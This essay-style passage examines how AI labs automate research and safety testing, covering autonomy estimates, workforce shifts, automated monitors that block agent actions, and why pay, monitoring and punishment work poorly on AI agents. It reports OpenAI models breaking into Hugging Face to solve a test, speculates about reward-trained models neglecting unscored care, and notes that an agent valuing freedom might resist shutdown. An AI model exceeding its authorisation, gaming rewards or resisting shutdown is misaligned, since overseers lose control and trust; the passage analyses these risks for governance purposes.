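Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without any person. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

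These figures are self-reported, and a company preparing to sell shares benefits from looking technically advanced. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted by Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about AI that improves itself. The stock market filing is somewhat more credible than a blog post, because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in a filing.

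METR, which provides the one outside check, studied Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR also found researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work could soon matter more.

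Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai. But the share of junior staff among new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an account of the company's own workforce study. Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the same time, so the study can't show that AI alone caused the fall.

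The staff's power to refuse depends on how many people must know about a decision and go along with it, and none of these figures measures that. An engineer who directs Claude and reads its output can still object, even if she hasn't typed a line of code for months, but she may know less about what she is approving. The same workforce study estimated that on some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions would take more than half the working week. However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input, which suggests that people were still making many of the decisions.

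### What could improve

An AI tester owns no shares, so it loses no money when a launch slips. It has no vesting schedule or mortgage and isn't hoping for a promotion, and colleagues can't shame it for a delay. Many of the causes of divergence described so far work through motives like these, and automating testing would remove those motives from that part of the lab's work.

AI might also apply a rule more evenly. People tend to read a rule more generously the evening before a launch. A program could check the records against every test the framework requires before every release, and fatigue wouldn't make it skip any. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Very good engineers had missed those bugs.

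Consistency across copies of a model can also hide errors. If every copy makes the same mistake about what counts as a warning sign, all the results will agree, and people may take the agreement for confirmation. If only one human tester made that mistake, her colleagues might notice that her results looked odd.

Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, including during the development of later versions of Claude. A model with a blind spot could miss the same blind spot in its successor, even if no one acted in bad faith.

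### Why pay and penalties don't carry over

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that AI agents may have no self-interest and still fail to act in the interests of the people they work for. Legal scholars once expected computers to be unusually faithful agents. Kolt quotes one who wrote that they "do not embezzle" and another who denied that a bot tries to maximise its own gain, but he notes that both were writing decades before the current systems. He thinks the law's three main ways of keeping human agents in line all work badly on AI.

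Incentives such as share schemes work because employees want money, and Hume's rules for knaves rely on self-interest in the same way. An AI agent won't necessarily be motivated by anything an employer can offer. A developer might try to give the agent a concern for its own wealth, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's reply that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. If a lab did this, its AI tester would have the same conflict of interest as the employee with $2 million in shares.

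Incentives can also address the wrong problem. According to Kolt, people often do harm because they are disloyal, while AI agents often do so because a task is unlike anything in their training. A bonus won't help an AI tester recognise a new kind of dangerous ability.

The second method, monitoring, is difficult because agents are so fast and numerous, and because checking everything by hand would defeat the purpose of using them. Labs therefore use AI to monitor the agents. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 actions, though some were presumably false alarms. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated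 review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases.

This monitoring is far more thorough than anything a lab could do to its human staff, and few employees would tolerate it. But people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so a lot depends on how the software ranks them. Kolt warns that monitoring agents are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a failure could do more damage if people have come to rely on them.

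The last method is punishment. An employer can dismiss a person, a court can fine or imprison her, and her colleagues can shun her. An AI agent doesn't by default value the money, freedom or reputation that these punishments take away. A lab can switch the agent off, but this may hurt the lab if it has come to depend on the agent. The lab could design the agent to value freedom so that it had something to lose, but that might give it a reason to resist being switched off.

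Kolt's argument is strong when applied to pay and penalties, but the rewards that developers use in reinforcement learning work a little like an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem can therefore return. If developers reward finished tasks because these are easy to score, the model may learn to finish tasks and neglect care that nobody scored. OpenAI's models had no bonus to gain when they broke into Hugging Face to solve a test, yet they went far outside what anyone had authorised.

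Training gives a lab more influence over an AI tester than over a human one, because the lab can't redesign an employee's conscience and can only hire someone else. But the lab can't be sure what a model has learned, just as an interviewer can't be sure about an applicant. The model may behave well in every situation the developers tested and still behave badly in others.

### The people who remain

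An AI system's behavior depends on the people who train it, write its instructions and decide which of its actions should trigger an alarm. A careless employee who runs one biology test herself can spoil only that test, but if she writes the instructions for the agents that run all the tests, she may spoil every one. Her motives therefore matter more than any single tester's did when people ran the tests.

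This makes the problem easier in one respect, because ten people who control the testing agents are easier to identify than 500 engineers who each have some discretion. The lab could choose the ten more carefully, pay them entirely in cash, and let an outside evaluator interview each of them in private.

But ten people who work closely together may care only about one another's approval, as Hume warned. They also have fewer colleagues who might notice a problem. One employee quoted by Anthropic said that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, and that each created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude helps faster, but a colleague who is never asked doesn't see what the other person is working on. Whistleblower laws and reporting channels rely on this kind of accidental knowledge, since the engineer who learned of the skipped biology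 test had to hear about it from somebody.

The shift towards senior staff could strengthen or weaken support for a launch. Senior employees often hold more shares, which gives them more reason to want one. But at Anthropic, if Marks is right, they are also the most concerned about the danger.

The labs could replace part of the unwritten check with a written one. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that no one should be able to direct the most capable systems alone, and that developers should audit models for hidden loyalties. For example, a safety framework could require a second person to approve any change to a testing agent's instructions, and require that a record of every change go to the board's safety committee. The approver would need to be someone the person making the change can't dismiss, and to understand the change well enough to refuse it.
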